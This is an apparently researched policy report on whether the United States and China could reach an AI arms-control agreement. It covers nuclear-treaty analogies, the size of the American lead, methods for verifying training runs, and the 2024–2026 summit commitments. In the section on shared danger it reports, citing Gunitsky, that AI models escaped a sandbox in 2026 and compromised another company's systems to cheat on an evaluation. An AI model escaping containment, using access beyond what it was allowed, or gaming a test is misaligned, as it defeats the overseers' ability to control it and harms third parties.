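A common objection to an AI agreement is that the United States is ahead. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) argues that every past bilateral agreement on strategic arms came about either because the two countries were already roughly equal or because the weaker one decided that it could not win and that a bad deal now was better than a worse one later. SALT II, START and New START set the same limits for both sides. Mahmood finds no case in which unequal states agreed to regulate a critical technology and the leader gave up its overall advantage.

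The bargains of 1963 and 1967 fit only part of this argument. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1963, but it had not given up the competition, since it caught up over the next decade. A UN resolution and a treaty open to all states are not strictly bilateral agreements, but Washington and Moscow controlled the wording of the resolution, so excluding it would save the rule mainly by narrowing what counts as bilateral. The claim that a weaker state signed because it could not win is also hard to test, since one can say this about almost any weaker state that signs.

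Neither side had a bomb in orbit, however, so both gave up the same thing, and the agreement left the American lead in missiles intact. The Baruch Plan failed when the two governments were unequal in the weapon it would have abolished. These cases suggest that unequal rivals can agree on limits that do not affect who is ahead, such as a promise about nuclear launch decisions. A cap on training is different, because the leader would lose its advantage if both countries had to stop at the same level, and the other would remain second if both froze where they were.

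McGuire instead attributes the agreements of 1963 to the Cuban missile crisis, which gave both leaderships a sense of shared responsibility. Nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing substantial before then. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. But Kennedy decided to seek an orbital agreement two weeks before the crisis began, so the crisis cannot explain why the Americans wanted one. It may help explain why the Soviet Union, which rejected the idea on the second day of the crisis, accepted it a year later.

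### How far ahead is the United States?

McGuire wrote before the 2026 Beijing summit that China was eight months behind in AI. Mahmood reported in November that estimates ranged from six to twelve months. Neither explains where these figures come from. Ferguson wrote in June that China's AI industry was approaching parity, and AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* also says the gap has shrunk to months.

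Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 performs about as well as the best models available from American companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire responds by citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments. Comparisons between released models also leave out what companies haven't released, so estimates of the lead in months are rough at best.

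The difference in computing power looks much larger. McGuire expected China to produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, while Mahmood puts the figure at about 4 per cent. Both figures count only what China makes. Its companies also buy American chips, smuggle them and rent access to them abroad, which helps to explain how China can make so few chips and be only months behind.

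#### The case for a longer lead

McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy under Biden, wants the United States to widen its lead in AI before it seeks a deal. McGuire thinks tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a serious threat and would value even modest limits on it. They would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models could detect cheating and make retaliation more dangerous. In September, McGuire also judged a deal extremely unlikely for now, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*.

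Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, says that a country that falls behind in AI may find it impossible to catch up, because better AI helps to build better AI (quoted in Thiessen, 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*). During the Cold War, by contrast, a country that fell behind in missiles could build more. If Brose is right, the leader in AI has less reason to fear later retaliation, and that fear is what sustains cooperation in a repeated game. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, so Brose has a commercial interest in the race.

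#### The case against waiting

Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual slowdown. They agree with McGuire that pressure can help, but they would use it to reach a deal China would accept.

Others think the pressure itself is dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American attempts to hold China back could cause a conflict and undo progress towards shared safety rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes a more specific risk. Deterrence works because each side's nuclear weapons can survive a first strike. If much better AI helped one country find and destroy the other's weapons, the weaker country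 might feel pressed to act before it lost them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

The nuclear record offers little evidence that a longer lead produces a deal. The American monopoly on the bomb did not persuade Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan. A government two years ahead may also see less reason to limit itself. McGuire's plan assumes that Washington would still offer China real restrictions on American AI once it was ahead. In 1946, however, Washington put its own concessions last.

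China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the two governments need not wait until conditions allow a comprehensive agreement. They could extend the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. That would be closer to the 1963 bargain, because it would not address who is ahead.

### Critics and defenders of the nuclear analogy

Researchers and politicians often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that the comparison is misdirecting American policy. A president can order a nuclear strike alone and kill millions of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company can also make a momentous decision alone, by releasing a model, but the harm comes later,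 when other people misuse it.

Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. This is a strong objection to copying nuclear treaties, which limit weapons that governments keep under guard. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving individuals so much power.

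AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* stresses that AI is much more widely useful than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses across the economy. Anyone can also copy and modify many advanced models. NIPP adds that countries compete in AI over computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy, which arms control was never designed to limit.

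Another criticism, from *Today's AI Threat* by Stanford University's CISAC, is that the danger of AI is more like nuclear winter, the slow spread of damage after a nuclear war, than like the explosions. The paper warns that treating AI as a sudden, total threat could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the nuclear arms race.

Defenders of the analogy usually make a narrower claim than the one its critics attack. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2024), Eoin McNamara accepts that governments own nuclear weapons while companies build AI, but he argues that the Cold War produced ways for rivals to reduce danger step by step. One is graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession and invites the other to match it. Roswell Gilpatric's public assurance in 1962 that the United States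 had no plans for orbital weapons worked somewhat like this, though the Soviet Union took a year to respond.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear verification that experts should do the technical work before a political opportunity appears. A later podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. That fits the difference in who builds the two technologies, because a government that cannot control its own AI companies has little to offer a rival.

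Bargaining between rivals depends on what each side wants, fears and can observe, whether they are bargaining over AI or bombs. This is true even though the critics are right that AI is not a weapon that governments can count and lock away, and even if AI has little else in common with a bomb.

### Does a shared danger help?

The American nuclear test Starfish Prime damaged the United States' own satellites, and losing control of an AI could also hurt its owner. The test damaged a British satellite, Ariel, as well, and AI experiments can likewise harm outsiders. *We’re all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, in July 2026 and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation.

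Governments have such fears too. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. But the two leaders may not fear the same thing. Gunitsky notes that China's state security minister described American AI as a threat to Chinese infrastructure, while its internet regulator warned about models escaping from sandboxes. The minister's fear gives China a reason to catch up with the United States, while the regulator's gives both countries a reason to slow down.

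Scientists could also measure the radiation from Starfish Prime, and better engineering could not have kept it away from American satellites. The risk of losing control of AI is much less certain. Suppose a government values a decisive lead at *V*, values the harm from losing control at *L*, and puts the chance of losing control at *p*. If its rival is holding back, racing ahead is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than *pL*. If *L* is ten times *V*, the government should stop when *p* is above 10 per cent.

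Prominent people in AI put the chance of a catastrophe at or above that threshold. Gunitsky lists estimates of 10 per cent from a safety researcher at Anthropic, 10 to 25 per cent from the company's chief executive and 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and warns that the numbers reflect personal confidence, not measured odds. A government that believed its engineers could reduce the risk to 2 per cent would still race. If it expected its rival to race anyway, it would face much of the danger even if it held back.

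Publishing a dangerous model resembles a nuclear test in space more closely than a secret training run does, because the developer cannot keep a public model away from people who would use it against the developer's own country. McGuire, who is otherwise pessimistic about cooperation, accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon.

Another advantage of the test ban was that both militaries could continue testing underground. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to keep developing dangerous models in isolation, but the models in the 2026 incidents escaped from sandboxes meant to isolate them.

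## How could rivals check limits on AI without exposing their secrets?

The governments that signed the 1963 test ban relied on their own instruments to detect nuclear explosions. A large AI training run causes no explosion, but it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Outsiders can observe some of this without permission, but they need the owner's cooperation to find out what the chips are computing. That brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

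### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a research group without access to secret intelligence estimates the size of AI data centres. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units and measure the fans to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gives a rough estimate of the computers' electrical power. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts estimated 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The group says about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

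The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders cleared the land, to August 2026. Coloured blurs in the images showed that a building's cooling fans were turning, which helped the analysts judge that it was operating. They estimate that the site uses 170 MW and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

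Satellite images can also contradict a company's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month show that workers had not finished the foundations. But according to the same study, satellites are better for following a known site than for finding a new one.

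*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, because sites of that size need large and unusual cooling plants. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single automated classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed every one below it, though intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

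Owners can also hide data centres deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 chips in one place, but they cannot rule it out. Even data centres that nobody is trying to hide can be hard to spot. A standard Amazon design, for example, holds tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its public database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a likely range of 30 to 79 per cent.

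Governments could also count chips before they reach a data centre. According to the United Nations (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and only three firms produce the high-speed memory the chips need.

Public records already show who owns most of these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even that would be far more than a secret training project would need.

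### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose an agreement applied to every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time. At roughly 1 kW per chip, including the rest of the server, the servers would use about 29 MW. Cooling and other equipment would raise the total to 35–41 MW.

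The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of run.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power for the chips | Would satellite images reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably, unless the owner hid it |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 145 MW | Almost certainly |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 million | 1,400 MW | Yes |

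Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It also finds the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would be close to the table's bottom row, though newer chips would need somewhat less power than the table shows. By contrast, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would prohibit training, could take place almost anywhere.

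Finding a large data centre does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. In satellite images, a site looks much the same whether it is training one enormous model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site in Memphis with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. At the speed assumed above, the whole site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days, compared with 36 days for Horinger. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month.

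Satellite images also cannot show whose work a data centre is running when several companies share it, as three do at Colossus 2. Infrared satellites might help show that a data centre is operating, since one launched in March 2026 can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but they could not distinguish between kinds of computation either.

### What cooperation could add

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The methods a treaty would need most were the least developed. The table compares the main options.

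| Method | What it could prove | What it would reveal | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and roughly where it is | A country's total computing power and where it keeps it | Not internationally, but feasible soon |
| Tamper-evident usage log | That declared work accounts for a site's activity | When the site is busy, and possibly more | Designs and partial versions |
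| Chips that attest to their own use | That a chip ran particular software | Little, if it works properly | For small jobs, not for the largest training runs |
| Re-running samples of a training record | That a developer trained a model as declared | The model and its data, unless a sealed facility does the check | In research |
| Inspection | What equipment is in a building | Anything the inspectors can see | Yes |
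| Whistleblower protection | Nothing by itself, but a tip tells inspectors where to look | Whatever the insider knows | Depends on each country's laws |

#### Chip registers

A register would list every advanced chip by identity number and record where it is from the factory until its owner scraps it. To check a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

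This would often show which country a chip was in, but not which building. It would not cover older chips that nobody registered. A complete register would also give a rival a list of targets, much as proof of missile numbers might have revealed where the missiles were.

#### Usage logs

Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and owners can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

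Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring a data centre's connections to the outside world instead. Their system would work as follows:

1. A device on the cables calculates a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
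3. Later, the inspecting country picks some hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching data to a sealed facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

If an operator had falsified one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records at random would give a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding a false one, however many records there were. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

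Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a few engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building by cable, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the model out.

A meter on the power supply would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia chips and found that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden work, because the energy needed for each operation varies. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

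#### Chips that attest to their own use

Some chips can run software in a protected area and sign a statement about it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that this is fast but requires trust in the company that made the chip. That is a serious obstacle between rivals, because China would have to trust keys installed by an American company and the United States would have to trust keys installed by Huawei.

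Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack Intel's version of the technology. Ansari adds that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem of trust by showing that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but they take far too much computing power to use on a large training run.

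#### Re-running samples

During training, a developer can regularly save copies of the model and record the data used between one copy and the next. An inspector then picks a few of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. This can confirm that the declared run is genuine, but it can't rule out undeclared runs.

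The inspector would need the model and its data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) suggests that the countries each bring computers they trust, run the same check on both sets and release only the agreed result. However, the same computation does not always give exactly the same answer on AI chips, and if inspectors allow for small differences, a cheater may be able to hide something in them.

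#### Inspectors and insiders

Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register and confirm that machines are switched off. The inspected country could limit what they learn, as the United States and Russia did by covering the warheads that New START inspectors counted. But inspections take a lot of staff and show only what is happening on the day of the visit.

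AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, notes that two countries can manage inspections of each other, but a treaty with many parties could require hundreds of mutual inspections, which are hard to coordinate without a neutral secretariat. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore not need a global authority to coordinate inspections, but an agreement covering every country with advanced chips might.

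Insiders could reveal a site that satellites had missed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how to protect whistleblowers from governments that want to silence them. Protecting them would be hardest in the countries where outsiders most needed their help. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might talk, and even a programme with a large workforce can stay secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme largely did for years.

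### Daley's agreement to declare large training runs

In August 2026, Daley described a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that shows how several of these methods could work together. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run on the covered chips that used more than a set amount of computation. Undeclared or unmonitored runs above that threshold would be violations, but neither country would have to stop building more powerful models.

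The agreement would work in four steps:

1. National laws require AI companies, cloud providers and data centre operators to keep tamper-evident records.
2. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries receives limited reports and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
3. If the figures do not match, the secretariat asks for access to the site.
4. If there has been a serious violation, the two governments apply consequences that they agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of market access.

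The secretariat could request access but not require it, so it would be closer to the commission that handled disputes under the 1972 missile treaties than to a global authority. Daley thinks both countries might accept such an agreement because it would reduce the danger of surprise. But if the leading country expected even a small lead to become a permanent monopoly, it would have little reason to share any warning.

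#### Three warnings

Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. To measure a training run, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy the network is. In the process, they could also learn which sites do military work and how quickly the country could expand its computing. Daley wants a system that separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the monitors have collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a rival state.

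Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A rival could store the reports and analyse them later with more capable AI, so a government has to consider what others may learn from the data in the future as well as today.

No instrument can determine how much certainty is enough. In the test-ban talks, opponents of a complete ban pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the construction work, and each camp could choose the assumptions that suited it. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement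 was worthless.

According to Daley, these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

The missile treaties suggest that governments can escape this cycle. The United States dropped its demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" because it would have had to accept the same from the Soviet Union. Reciprocity may do less to limit demands for access in AI agreements if one country believes it has far more secrets to lose.

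#### Detecting a violation in time

Monitors have to detect a violation before the developer has finished and copied the model. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example would take 100 days on 29,000 chips, which might leave time to arrange a visit. The same run would take less than three days on all of Colossus 2, so for sites of that size, monitors would need records during the run.

Daley proposes that experts from both countries start testing verification methods before treaty negotiations begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI experts would have to work much faster. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

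Others are more optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that rivals could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. It says checks on AI development in data centres could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could do this without exposing state or company secrets. This does not contradict Daley, who mainly doubts that governments would accept the remaining uncertainty. No such system has yet faced a state determined to defeat it.

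### What even good monitoring would miss

Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the number of chips needed would fall from 29,000 to 290. Negotiators could lower the limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail before efforts to monitor known ones.

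Developers can also spread computing over many places. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, across several continents using ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but the method weakens the assumption that training must happen in one large building. Monitors who watched only the leading companies would also miss much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025.

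A model can also improve after the original training run. Its developer can train it further on a specific task, transfer abilities from a larger model or give it more time to compute each answer. None of these requires another run above the limit, so a country could keep to a cap on training while its AI became considerably more dangerous.

Secret military use is the hardest problem. The same data centre can serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and governments are likely to refuse inspection of their military sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 100,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

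### Which promises could each side check?

| Promise | How a rival could check it | How well it would work now |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more giant data centres | Satellite images | Well |
| Close a chip factory | Satellite images and electricity data | Well |
| Declare or limit large training runs | Chip register, usage logs, re-running samples and inspection | Poorly, but perhaps well within a few years |
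| Test a model for dangerous abilities before release | Joint tests or attesting chips | Only if the developer gives access |
| Stop improving existing models | No reliable method | Hardly at all |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | No known method | Not at all |

The United States and China could check the first two promises mainly by national technical means, such as satellites. Large data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, so each side would have plenty of time to notice a new one. They could make this easier by promising, as in the 1972 missile treaties, not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. AMC Insights found such clauses only in treaties between two parties, so they would suit an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

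Checking promises about training runs and safety tests requires access to the machines, because that is where the evidence is. A government could start with less revealing forms of access, such as a chip register or hashes, and let inspectors in only if those records were inconsistent.

The promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is different because it concerns how people make decisions, not their equipment. A missile or drone looks the same from outside whether a person or an AI chose its target. An inspector could watch an exercise in which an officer gives the order, but the same system might work without the officer in a war. Written records would not prove compliance either, because the government that made the promise would control them.

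Such a promise may still hold for nuclear launch decisions, where neither government has much reason to break it. It is much less likely to hold for drones, which may be more effective when they do not have to wait for a human decision.

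## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the leaders of the United States and China had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and their governments had promised to hold talks and warn each other of AI incidents. An American official also described a broader promise about human involvement in major military actions. The two countries had signed no treaty on AI and accepted no limits on chips, training runs or models.

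### Human control over nuclear weapons, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these promises in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In its summary of the meeting, the White House reported agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The summary has no legal force, so either government could drop the promise without notice.

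The promise also allows AI to play a large part in decisions about nuclear weapons. A president could make the final decision after an AI system had reported incoming missiles, ranked the possible responses and recommended one. Lonergan warns that bringing AI into the military decisions of two nuclear powers creates new risks even if humans keep control of the weapons. In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government similarly listed "strategic miscalculation" among the risks of military AI.

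### The Washington summit, September 2026

The Biden administration held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi announced new channels for dialogue at their Beijing summit. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of these channels as uncertain.

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

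After the visit, the White House published a list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares their wording on AI.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
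| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together. The obvious difference is what they call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and coined "super intelligence" to replace it. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout its official English text, and the Chinese state news agency still used that term in November. The discrepancy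 is minor, but it is a reason to be careful with American accounts of an agreement that Beijing has not confirmed.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define the word. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each government can therefore decide whether to report an event, and the other would find it hard to show that failing to report it broke the agreement.

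China also published its own account of the leaders' talks, which includes the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". This is not one of the eight points in the ministry's list, so it looks more like a Chinese position than a joint commitment. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

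The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Chinese text does not connect this memorandum to AI, but it could matter if an autonomous drone or ship caused a confrontation.

American officials quickly sought to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

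### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent said only that the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue", which does not mean that delegations had met. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) presented the speech as the start of the talks, but a week later EconoTimes still described them as due.

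Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. They may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised exchange. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests officials already counted an earlier discussion as the first. The first was probably the AI discussion during the pre-summit trade talks, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September.

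### The Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his words, in which he described the rule in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
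- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover a single drone choosing a single target, while the other two would probably allow it. Bessent did not say what makes an action "major". "Involved" is also weaker than "control", which the American government used in 2024. An officer who starts an operation and leaves the targeting to software is arguably involved in it.

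The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. It attributes this statement to Xi alone, although elsewhere it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

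These accounts are compatible, since Trump and Xi may have agreed on the rule in conversation and Beijing may have chosen not to publicise it. But the evidence for a joint promise about military AI comes from one American official in an interview. The three-way declaration with Russia on the same day adds no evidence, because Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) does not include AI in its list of subjects.

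The rule may not require either military to change much. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve every strike. In UN talks in 2018, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that the term covered only weapons that could not be stopped once launched, which few commanders would want. If both governments interpret human involvement loosely, they can follow the rule and still deploy the autonomous systems they want.

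Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan, who wrote before the Shenzhen meeting, argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make them less likely to escalate a conflict by accident. She says the September measures would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

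Lonergan thinks both governments worry about AI affecting decisions on nuclear weapons, which gives them a reason to want such measures. But both also want to lead in technology, so they have reason to go no further. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

Her description fits the dialogue and the incident channel well. It fits the promises about human control less well, because those promises limit conduct. A military that took them seriously would have to give up some uses of AI, though nobody can verify compliance.

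#### The 1963 hotline

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to set up a direct connection, specifying the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment each would supply. Each also promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link opened on 30 August.

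President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate. He told Kosygin where they were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war.

The hotline helped with misunderstandings, but it could not remove conflicts of interest. During the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert, including its nuclear forces, to discourage Moscow from sending troops.

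#### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

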